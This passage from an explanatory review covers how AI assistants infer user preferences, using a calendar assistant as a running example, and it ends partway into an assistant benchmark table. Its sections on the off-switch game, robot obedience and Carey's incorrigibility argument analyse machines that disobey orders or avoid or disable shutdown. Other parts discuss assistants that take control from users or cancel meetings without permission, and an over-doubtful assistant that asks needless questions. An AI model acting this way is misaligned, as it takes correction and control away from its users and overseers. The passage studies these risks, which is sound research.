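Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the noisy-choice formula but added two systematic sources of error. The first is false belief, as when someone walks to a shop without knowing that it has closed. The second is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, with the steepest drop at the start. Suppose a person divides the value of a benefit by $1+d$ when it is $d$ days away. They will take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's 110 is worth 55 to them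 now. They will also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day they will switch to the 100.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented characters. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she gives in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very erratically or prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist a nearby doughnut.

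In another test, a character made three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A program without hyperbolic discounting infers that the character preferred doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. The program with discounting gave a 59 per cent probability that the character preferred the café, because the café trip included a detour like Beth's. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54 per cent agreed that the character preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

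This is weak support, because both figures are close to even and the margin includes 50 per cent. In another experiment, which gave clearer results, the researchers told 120 people that a character knew all the relevant facts and showed them evidence that the character liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walks. Neither experiment could show whether the inferences were correct, because the characters were invented and had no real preferences. At most, the experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble a human observer's. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

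An assistant that doesn't account for a user's systematic errors can be confidently wrong about what she wants. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person named Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last one. Two programs try to infer how much she cares about finishing. The first assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days without work, it is very confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she does the work on the ninth day, its estimate returns almost to where it started, because it now attributes her behaviour over all nine days to noise. The second program allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An assistant that relied on the first program could have withdrawn her submission on the sixth day,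 even though she was going to finish the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans give other examples of the same problem. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew the opening hours may infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, it may infer that they enjoy resetting them. A program can also overestimate what a person can do. If a user misses four meetings because they have lost access to the meeting link, an assistant that doesn't know this might infer that they chose not to attend.

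Checking a program's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. A program that identifies the goal correctly but makes a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it could easily score lower. The first program's error causes trouble only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the program predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut.

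Sometimes even unlimited evidence about behaviour doesn't show what a person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The assumption that Bob values smoking predicts what he does in almost any circumstances, yet most people would not want Bob's assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Some writers suggest relying on the choices people make after careful thought, but Steinhardt and Evans say that how to turn that idea into a safe and workable program is an open problem.

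Accounting for a user's failings also carries a risk. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when a person isn't fully rational, an agent that maximises the person's inferred reward can do better by taking control than by letting them act. An assistant that believes its user really wants to attend on Mondays might start declining every competing invitation. Even if it were right about the preference, the user would not have given it permission to decline them.

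### Small errors in the account of the user

A developer might include forgetting and temptation in the model but get their strength slightly wrong. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a mathematical framework for working out what kinds of error each standard behavioural model can tolerate. The standard models assume that people choose optimally, that they follow the noisy-choice formula, or that they follow a close relative of it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far real behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. It concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

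A simple calculation, not taken from their work, shows how this can happen. Suppose attending a meeting takes one unit of effort today and brings a benefit, such as a better chance of promotion, in a year's time, and that the user values a benefit a little less for each week of waiting. If the assistant assumes that each week reduces the value by 1 per cent, it will infer from a skipped meeting that the user thinks the benefit is worth less than $1/0.99^{52}$, or about 1.7 units. If the true reduction is 5 per cent a week, the limit should be $1/0.95^{52}$, or about 14.4 units. An error of four percentage points a week has made the assistant's limit less than an eighth of what it should be, and the assistant may conclude that a meeting the user values highly is hardly worth attending.

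Skalse and Abate's conclusion covers how large the errors can be, but not how large they usually are with real users. An assistant still can't tell from the behaviour alone whether its own error is large.

The right model of a user may also change while the assistant is observing them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They consider learners who eventually do about as well, on average, as if they had used the best fixed strategy from the start, and learners who gradually settle into the noisy-choice pattern. For each kind, they prove either that some methods of inferring preferences come with guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible. A newly promoted manager may miss meetings in the first month because they don't yet know which ones matter. An assistant that gives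 those weeks the same weight as later ones will wrongly infer that the manager prefers to skip those meetings.

### Inferring a user's limits from what they do

Recent work tries to estimate an individual user's limits instead of assuming them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user who acts sensibly on what they remember but forgets some of it. They tested the idea in a small simulated maze, where the user has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at the end of a corridor. At every step, the user has a fixed probability of forgetting the object.

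The simulated users adapted to their own forgetfulness. Those with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right place, while those with a 70 per cent chance of forgetting at each step went back to check. Users who forgot immediately guessed without looking. An observer who knew nothing about their memory might have concluded that they didn't care which object they reached.

The program estimated each user's forgetting rate from their movements. Early on, it could confuse rates as different as 40 and 60 per cent, because they can lead to similar movements. After 100 steps, its average error was below one percentage point. A simulated assistant used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left users with good memories alone, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told those with almost no memory where to go. The calendar assistant needs to make this kind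 of distinction, since forgetful users want a reminder and indifferent ones don't.

However, the program was given the user's goal, the maze's layout and how memories disappear. It only had to find one number from eleven possible values, and the simulated users followed exactly the kind of model it assumed. The test therefore provides no evidence about the misspecification that concerns Skalse and Abate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users.

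In a later paper, *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the same researchers do treat the user's goals as unknown. Their assistant proposes changes, for instance to a piece of code, and the user accepts or rejects them. A rejection can mean that the user doesn't want the change, or that it would take too much effort to check. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta V - \rho\, g(d))}},$$

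where $\Delta V$ is how much the user would gain from the change, $d$ is its size, and $g(d)$ is how much harder it becomes to check as it grows. The number $\rho$ measures how much that difficulty puts this user off, and $\kappa$ plays the same part as $\beta$ in the noisy-choice model.

The paper uses $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $g(d) = d^2$ for illustration. With these values, if the assistant proposes rearranging the user's whole week, a change of size 3 that would be worth 3 units to them, the user has about an 18 per cent chance of accepting. They are equally likely to accept a change that takes no effort to check and would leave them 1.5 units worse off. An assistant that read every rejection as dislike would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

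Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about $\rho$ is one the user will probably reject. With the same numbers, and a gain equal to the size of the change, acceptance and rejection are equally likely at size 2. The most informative proposal is about size 3, and the user accepts it only about one time in six. An assistant that always suggests what its user is most likely to accept can therefore miss useful evidence about why they say no. Learning about the user also requires some effort from them, because they have to look at proposals they will probably turn down.

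The researchers tested their planning method only in simulations, where it did better than simpler methods when the effort of checking proposals was the main obstacle. In the model, this effort depends on the size of the change. A real user might also reject a small change because it arrived during a phone call, but an assistant using this model would have to attribute that rejection to dislike, the size of the change or random noise.

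## When to act, ask or wait under uncertainty

The calendar assistant rarely knows for certain why its user missed a meeting, so it has to choose what to do while several explanations are still possible. Under a rule from decision theory, it chooses the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of what the option would be worth under each explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is.

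### The cancellation in numbers

Suppose cancelling the series has a value of 5 to the user if it is right and −100 if it is wrong. Leaving the meeting alone has a value of 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts the user. These figures are illustrative, but a wrong cancellation should weigh far more than a needless meeting because it affects the whole team and is hard to undo.

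Let $q$ be the probability that cancelling is right. Cancelling without asking is then worth $5q - 100(1-q)$. Asking is worth $5q - 1$, because the assistant cancels only if the user agrees. This assumes that users always reply and never reply by mistake, which is optimistic.

| $q$ | Leave it | Ask | Cancel | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 | −89.50 | Leave it |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | −21.25 | Ask |
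| 0.94 | 0 | 3.70 | −1.30 | Ask |
| 0.9995 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.95 | Cancel |

Asking is better than leaving the meeting alone when $5q > 1$, which means $q$ is above 0.2. Cancelling is better than asking when the expected damage from a wrong cancellation, $100(1-q)$, is less than the 1 unit lost by asking, which means $q$ is above 0.99. The benefit of 5 doesn't affect the upper threshold because the assistant obtains it whether it asks or cancels.

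After four blank reports, the probability that the user never attends is 0.75 if the assistant considers that the user may be phoning in, and 0.9995 if it doesn't. Using these values for $q$ is generous to the assistant, since a user who never attends may still want the meeting to take place. The assistant asks the user if it uses 0.75, but cancels the series if it uses 0.9995, expecting to gain 4.95 units. If 0.75 is the right probability, cancelling is worth −21.25 units.

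If the second assistant had given "attends, but leaves no trace" a prior of even 0.15 per cent, $q$ would have stayed just below 0.99 and the assistant would have asked, which would have saved the meeting.

If interrupting the user does more than about 4.8 units of harm, perhaps because they are giving a speech, asking is not the best option at any value of $q$. The assistant should then leave the meeting alone if $q$ is below about 0.95 and cancel it if $q$ is higher.

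### LookOut and the learning agents before it

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this rule to LookOut, an assistant that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

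Horvitz begins with a choice between acting and not acting, when the user may or may not have the goal in question. The assistant should act if the probability that the user has the goal exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\text{harm of an unwanted action}}{\text{harm of an unwanted action} + \text{benefit of a wanted action}}.$$

For the cancelled series this is 100/105, or about 0.95. If the assistant can also ask, there are usually two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

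How sure an assistant should be before it acts or asks depends on the user's circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be surer before opening it. The window does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. Users in a hurry lose more when help doesn't come, so the assistant can act when it is less sure.

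LookOut also had to decide how long to wait before offering help. Horvitz found that users spent more time, up to a limit, on longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. The paper gives data on this timing but no test of whether the thresholds served users better than simpler ones would have.

Earlier agents used simple confidence thresholds to decide when to act. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes, 1993) describes an assistant that learns by imitating its user and from the user's corrections and hypothetical examples. Kozierok described a version for scheduling meetings that let users hand over tasks gradually as they came to trust it. These agents compare a new situation with ones they remember and attach a confidence level to the action the user took in the most similar case. The user sets two thresholds. The agent suggests the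 action if its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, and carries it out if its confidence is above the higher "do-it" threshold.

A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 for acting ignores the differences between actions. At a confidence of 0.94, the agent would cancel the series, although the value of cancelling in the table is −1.30. The same threshold is too strict for filing an email if correct filing gains 1 unit and a mistake loses 2. By the expected-value rule, the agent should file the email whenever its confidence is above about 0.67. It should never ask, because a question loses 1 unit, as much as correct filing gains.

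LookOut also let users set both of its thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly putting a value on the outcomes. A user who wants the agent to act without asking whenever its confidence is above 0.9 is treating a mistake as only ten times as bad as a question. Many users would still find it easier to choose a threshold than to put a number on how bad a cancelled meeting would be.

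Both methods depend on accurate confidence estimates. An agent that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence will act too often, even if its user has set the thresholds carefully.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the assistant's decision is expected to become once it has an answer, before the cost of asking. If $y$ stands for the possible answers and $U(a)$ for the value of action $a$, it is

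$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The first term is the value of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best action without an answer. When $q$ is 0.75, the assistant can expect 3.75 units if it hears the answer before deciding. If it doesn't ask, its best action is to leave the meeting alone, which is worth 0. The answer is therefore worth 3.75 units, more than the 1 unit lost by asking. When $q$ is 0.9995, the answer is worth only 0.05 units, because it would almost never change the decision.

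An answer can be worth more when the assistant is fairly confident than when it is least certain. With these numbers, it is worth 2.5 units when $q$ is 0.5 but about 4.8 when $q$ is 0.95. At 0.95, cancelling is probably right, but the risk of being wrong still slightly outweighs the likely benefit. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most, because that question may be irrelevant to the task. Their method, REVOIR, asks only if asking is worth more than acting after accounting for the drawbacks of both.

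Researchers use the term "value of information" in different ways. Tang and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the term for the whole value the assistant can expect after the answer, without subtracting what it could have achieved by acting at once.

The reply to "Should I cancel the series?" can also give the assistant permission. If permission is a hard limit, as Tang and colleagues argue it should be, the assistant may not cancel without asking, even when $q$ is 0.9995. By its own estimate, it then gets 4.00 units instead of 4.95, a loss slightly smaller than the penalty for asking one question.

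Tang and colleagues also forbid any action whose probability of causing a severe loss exceeds a fixed cap. With a cap of 0.1 per cent on losses of 100 units or more, the assistant could cancel only if $q$ were at least 0.999. The cap would not stop the assistant that never considered the phone, because it relies on the same faulty probability, but the permission rule would.

Waiting can also have value, since an assistant that does nothing today can still act next week. Suppose next Monday's chat log will show whether the user takes part, and one more needless meeting is a loss of 0.1 units. When $q$ is 0.75, waiting for the log is worth 0.75 × 4.9, or about 3.7 units, more than asking now is worth. Waiting for another attendance report would gain nothing, because one more blank wouldn't change $q$.

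### The same probability from different evidence

Suppose two users each have a 75 per cent chance of declining the next Friday afternoon invitation. The assistant has watched the first user decline 150 of 200 such invitations and has found no pattern. The second user is new, and the assistant knows only that three quarters of users decline every Friday afternoon invitation while the rest accept them all.

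For a single invitation, the rule treats the two users alike. If a wrong guess loses the user 0.5 units, declining on their behalf has an expected loss of 0.125, so it isn't worth asking a question that loses them 1 unit. But the first user's answer would help only with the current invitation, while the second user's would help for as long as the habit lasts. Over fifty Fridays, the second user's answer would avoid about 6 units of expected loss, provided that the user would not have corrected the assistant anyway. The second user's 75 per cent is also less reliable, because it comes entirely from other people.

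An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, argue that assistants should track where a probability comes from. If a user's own record shows that their choices vary, the assistant might take the most likely action, as long as the user can reverse it. If the probability comes mostly from other people's data, the assistant should ask. In the paper's example, a home assistant adjusts the lights automatically when it has often seen what the user prefers in that situation, but only suggests the change when the situation is new.

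What an assistant should ask also depends on why it is uncertain. If it knows only what most people like, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows the user's general preference but not the current situation, it might ask whether they are working at the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant should wait instead of asking. An and colleagues also suggest that an assistant should stop asking when the answers show that the user has no stable preference. Their paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiments.

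The calendar assistant's 75 per cent depends on an assumption about how many people join by phone. Asking the user "Do you usually phone in?" would remove the need for that assumption on all future Mondays, so the answer is worth more than the 3.75 units calculated for this decision alone.

### Assistance games

So far $q$ has been given. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model that also includes how the assistant learns what the user wants. A person and a machine share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine tries to maximise the reward while still uncertain about it, using the person's actions as evidence. This approach is also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person can choose their actions partly to inform the machine, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning they behave as if nobody were watching.

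In the version that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed for conversation, the shared reward is the value of the finished task minus the burden on the user of reading questions, answering them and putting up with wrong actions. If the user can easily correct the assistant after it acts, the assistant can learn as much by acting first as by asking, so it doesn't need to ask. This might work for a draft email to the user's team, but not for the cancelled series.

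Assistance games are hard to solve exactly. A common simplification is to fix a model of how the user behaves and work out the assistant's best response to it. The result depends on how realistic that model is.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

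Suppose the person knows $U$ and allows the action only if $U$ is not negative. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, because the person stops every harmful action. Without waiting, the machine's better option is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. The gain from *deferral*, meaning that the machine leaves the decision to the person, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

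This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. For the cancelled series it is 3.75 when $q$ is 0.75 and 0.05 when $q$ is 0.9995. These figures equal the value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether the action is good.

The gain from checking is zero when the machine is sure of the sign of $U$, even if it is unsure of the size. An assistant that thinks a cancellation is worth between 3 and 8 units expects no gain from checking. The gain also shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident of the sign. If its beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the gain is about 0.40 when the mean is 0, 0.08 when the mean is 1, and less than 0.01 when the mean is 2.

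Deferring to the person helps only because their choice depends on $U$. If they pressed the switch at random, deferring would be no better than picking the better of the other two options. An agent that treated its user's interruptions as random would have reason to disable the switch.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. A calendar assistant with exaggerated doubts would ask about meetings even when its records already showed what the user wanted, and it would be worse at deciding which change to propose.

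The game also covers only one decision, and the person's response is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Users who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who sometimes make the wrong decision. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

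To analyse such cases, they assume that the person follows the noisy-choice formula and that the machine's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The gain from deferral becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when the person is better at telling good actions from bad. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. When this second term is larger than the first, the machine does better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't defer.

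A small error rate in the user's answers can give a confident assistant a reason not to ask, even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the calendar's user gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. When $q$ is 0.75, asking is still worth about 3.2 units. When $q$ is 0.9995, asking is worth 4.90 and cancelling without asking is worth 4.95, because the assistant considers the user more likely to be wrong than itself.

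*The Off-Switch Game* assumes normal distributions and the noisy-choice formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions usually unrealistic and extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In this general version, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that receives many orders and learns from them what the person wants. If the machine's model is correct and the person sometimes gives poor orders, the machine does best by occasionally disobeying. On average, it never does worse than a machine that always obeys, and in the long run it does better.

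### Models that are wrong

That result holds only if the machine's model is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested incorrect models, in simulations where the person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features of each. When the model left out some of these features, the machine obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

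An assistant whose model of the user is too simple can mistake a sensible instruction for an error. Suppose a calendar assistant assumes that its user wants meetings to be either as short or as long as possible. The user can choose 15, 30 or 60 minutes and picks 30. No preference the assistant can represent makes 30 the best choice, so it will overrule the user.

Milli and colleagues recommend that developers err towards models with more features. They also favour a *maximum-likelihood* method, in which the machine acts on whichever preferences best explain the person's orders so far, without using a prior. With this method, the machine acts the same way even if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are. It is also at least as likely to follow the person's first order as it would be with any other estimate of their preferences.

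Their test for missing features uses this last property. The machine obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it probably lacks some features and should go on obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

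Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about what a person wants is not enough to make a machine act safely. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's two possible values as 2 and 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain what the person wants, but it always takes the risky action because both values are greater than 1.

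In 5 per cent of cases, the fault occurs and the risky action is harmful to the person, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. It stays negative if the machine has an off switch but may ignore it. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't, which raises the average result to 0.9.

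Even a hard-coded off switch fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the person can use it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't work reliably either. If the reward is too large, a machine that is working properly will shut down as well. If the reward only makes up for what the machine would lose by shutting down, a faulty machine will avoid the switch whenever doing so gives it even a small advantage.

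Carey also describes a fault that the trial period of Milli and colleagues would miss. A calendar assistant has this fault if it records "cancel one meeting" and "cancel the series" as the same action, "cancel". During the trial, the user cancels one meeting every week, and the assistant correctly predicts "cancel" each time. After the trial, the assistant does the cancelling itself and deletes the series.

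*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as one over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. The two sides are closer in practice than that suggests, since Milli and colleagues also want present-day machines to err towards obedience. They argue for disobedience in machines with accurate models, while Carey worries that nobody will know when a model is accurate enough. He proposes putting the shutdown function in a small, simple module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the program is faulty. He thinks researchers could describe such a system within the framework of assistance games.

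A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), proves that an assistance-game agent will accept being shut down under four conditions. Two of them are that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The calendar assistant doesn't meet the latter condition, because the user knows about the phone calls and the assistant doesn't.

### Planning for mistakes

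Developers can also make an assistant more cautious than the expected-value rule requires, for example by having it prefer actions that the user can reverse. Suppose the assistant could announce the cancellation and carry it out a day later unless the user objects. If cancelling is right, this is worth 4.5 units, slightly less than cancelling at once, because the user has to read the notice. If cancelling is wrong, the user objects, and the loss is 2 units.

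| Option | If cancelling is right | If cancelling is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the meeting alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 4 | −1 |
| Announce, then cancel after a day | 4.5 | −2 |
| Cancel now | 5 | −100 |

When $q$ is 0.75, the delayed cancellation is worth about 2.9 units, slightly more than asking. When $q$ is 0.9995, cancelling now still has the higher expected value, by 0.45 units. An assistant that always chose the delay would give up those 0.45 units, but it would protect the user when its probabilities were wrong. If its model had left out the phone and the true probability were 0.75, delaying would gain about 2.9 units on average, while cancelling now would lose 21.25.

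The delayed cancellation works only if the user sees the notice. If the user overlooks one notice in twenty, it is worth about 1.65 units when $q$ is 0.75, and asking is again the better choice. It is still an autonomous action, so the user would have to agree to it in advance.

A system can also limit the damage by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of an appointment, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. This leaves the user to finish the task, but Horvitz recommends it because a small step in the right direction saves users from having to undo a larger mistake.

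An assistant can also choose actions that leave later choices available. Cancelling only next Monday's meeting leaves the rest of the series in place, and later meetings can still provide evidence of the user's preferences. But it brings only about a fiftieth of the benefit of cancelling a year of weekly meetings, and the assistant has to decide again every week. Doing nothing can also remove options. If an invitation expires at noon, an assistant that waits until the afternoon has in effect declined it.

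An and colleagues describe a controller for heating and ventilation that discards plans whose results are too uncertain. If no safe plan remains, it switches to a reliable backup controller. This forgoes any benefit the discarded plans would have brought. For the calendar assistant, the backup would usually be to leave the meeting unchanged.

Worst-case planning, a stricter approach still, has the assistant consider every plausible account of what the user wants and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. It can be combined with *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The agent treats the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, but as good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, several goals may fit that evidence equally well, so the agent avoids actions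 that would be disastrous under any of them.

Suppose a user who is thinking of weekly meetings tells the assistant to keep Mondays free of meetings, and the yearly review then appears on a Monday. The assistant can't tell from the instruction whether the user wants no Monday meetings at all or just never thought about the review. An assistant that guards against the worse mistake, removing a review the user wanted to keep, would leave it in place. Some users who do want every Monday meeting gone would then have to repeat the instruction.

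Taken literally, worst-case planning can make an assistant useless. It picks the option with the best worst result, which in the table is leaving the meeting alone, since even asking loses 1 unit if the meeting should stay. An assistant that planned this way would never ask about anything. A less extreme rule is to pick the option that risks falling least short of the best choice in hindsight. Asking could fall short by at most 1 unit, compared with 2 for the delayed cancellation, 5 for leaving the meeting alone and 100 for cancelling now, so under this rule the assistant would ask.

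Worst-case planning also depends on which explanations the assistant counts as plausible. If it has to allow for every conceivable user, almost any action could be disastrous for somebody. Suppose instead that it ignores explanations with a probability below 0.1 per cent. The assistant that never considered the phone gives a probability of 0.05 per cent to the only explanation in which the user attends, so it drops that explanation and calculates that cancelling will gain at least 5 units.

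## Tests of how well assistants predict users' choices

By the early 1990s, researchers were testing calendar programs that learned from their users on office workers. Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built one called Calendar Apprentice. Whenever a user entered a meeting, it suggested a length, place and time, which the user could accept or type over. Every night the program revised its rules to fit the meetings the user had actually scheduled, and in about five user-years it learned several thousand rules. Its accuracy fell when a new semester changed its users' timetables.

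Later programs tried to predict whether people would attend meetings. In 2001, Mynatt and Tullio estimated attendance from the entries in a person's calendar, and their successor system, Augur, showed such estimates to colleagues on a shared calendar. Coordinate, which Horvitz and colleagues described in 2002, also used activity on a person's computers and other devices. These programs predicted habits but left people to decide how to act on the predictions. A wrong forecast could send a colleague to an empty office, but it did not remove the meeting from the calendar.

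Agents built on language models can make decisions for the user, and most tests of them use simulated users. Simulated users let researchers give every agent the same history and know the right answer to every question. But the simulation's rules determine those answers, and real users may not follow such rules.

### Choosing between overlapping meetings

In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn which of several overlapping meetings a user would attend. They interviewed people in research laboratories and technology companies, studied anonymised calendars, and wrote priorities for each job, such as putting deadlines or staff management first. Each simulated user has a job and a set of these priorities, which the agent can't see. A program fills a year of the user's calendar and adds conflicts, each with one correct choice that follows from the priorities.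 Three human reviewers checked each conflict for plausibility.

In the main test, the agent sees five overlapping events, the organisation chart and the user's last twenty decisions. It has to accept exactly one event and decline the rest, so a random guess would be wrong 80 per cent of the time. The test uses ten simulated users with 104 decisions each.

The models did much better than chance but improved little with experience. GPT-5 made the wrong choice in 39 per cent of the first 25 decisions and 35 per cent of all 104. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 40 and 38 per cent. The best of the models, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, made 16 per cent fewer errors in the last quarter of the year than in the first, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models can't refine their idea of a user over time is slightly too strong. But a human assistant who had watched a manager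 choose between meetings a hundred times would probably have learned more. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Showing a smaller Qwen3 model more of a user's past decisions, up to twenty, didn't reliably improve its predictions. Twenty decisions contain a good deal of evidence about someone's priorities, but the model has to infer those priorities again from the raw record each time.

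In PEARL, the paper's training method, the agent keeps up to ten short notes about the user's priorities, which it can read or revise before each decision. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use these notes. They rewarded it for valid answers, correct decisions, ranking the right event near the top, and consulting or updating its notes. For decision $t$ out of $N$, the weight on using the notes was $0.5(1 - t/N)$ and the weight on ranking was $0.5\,t/N$, so the training rewarded learning about the user early in the year and applying the lessons later.

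Without training, the small model was wrong 45 per cent of the time. Access to the notes alone reduced this only to 41 per cent, because the model hadn't learned what to write in them. Training it to imitate correct decisions, without notes, reduced the error rate to 27 per cent. With PEARL the rate was 12 per cent, and the model made 76 per cent fewer errors in the last quarter of the year than in the first.

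Part of this gain may not carry over to real people. Every simulated user's priorities come from the same kind of job-based rules, and the researchers pooled the calendars of 40 such users before randomly dividing them into training and validation sets. A model trained on these calendars can learn how the simulation assigns priorities as well as how to work out an unfamiliar user's priorities, so its advantage over untrained models reflects both. Li and colleagues also point out that real decisions depend on tiredness, stress and personal relationships, which calendars rarely record.

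Even an error rate of 12 per cent means about twelve wrong choices in 104. The test counts these errors equally, although missing a doctor's appointment matters more than missing a reading group. In one conflict, a doctor's appointment clashed with a meeting about a moderately serious technical fault. GPT-5 chose the appointment. A larger Qwen3 model chose the meeting, reasoning that the user's absence might slow the repair and that people can usually rebook a doctor's appointment. Its reasoning left out the waiting list, the risk to the user's health and the option of sending a colleague to the meeting.

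### Details to infer and details to ask about

Unlike the calendar test, *iPrefBench* lets the agent ask the user questions. It scores the agent separately on details in the user's history and details only the user knows. For example, if the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant they mean, but not how many people are coming this time.

The agents operated a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. All 130 tasks belonged to one fictional user, Jordan Avery. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played Jordan and had instructions to answer only the question asked. It also judged whether each agent had carried out the required actions and made the choices Jordan wanted. An agent had to get all of these actions and choices right to succeed at a task.

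The table below shows the seven agents' test results as percentages. Some details were known only to the user, and the "asked for" column gives the share of these that the agent requested.

| Agent | Actions completed | Right on details in the history | Right on details only the user knew | Asked for | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
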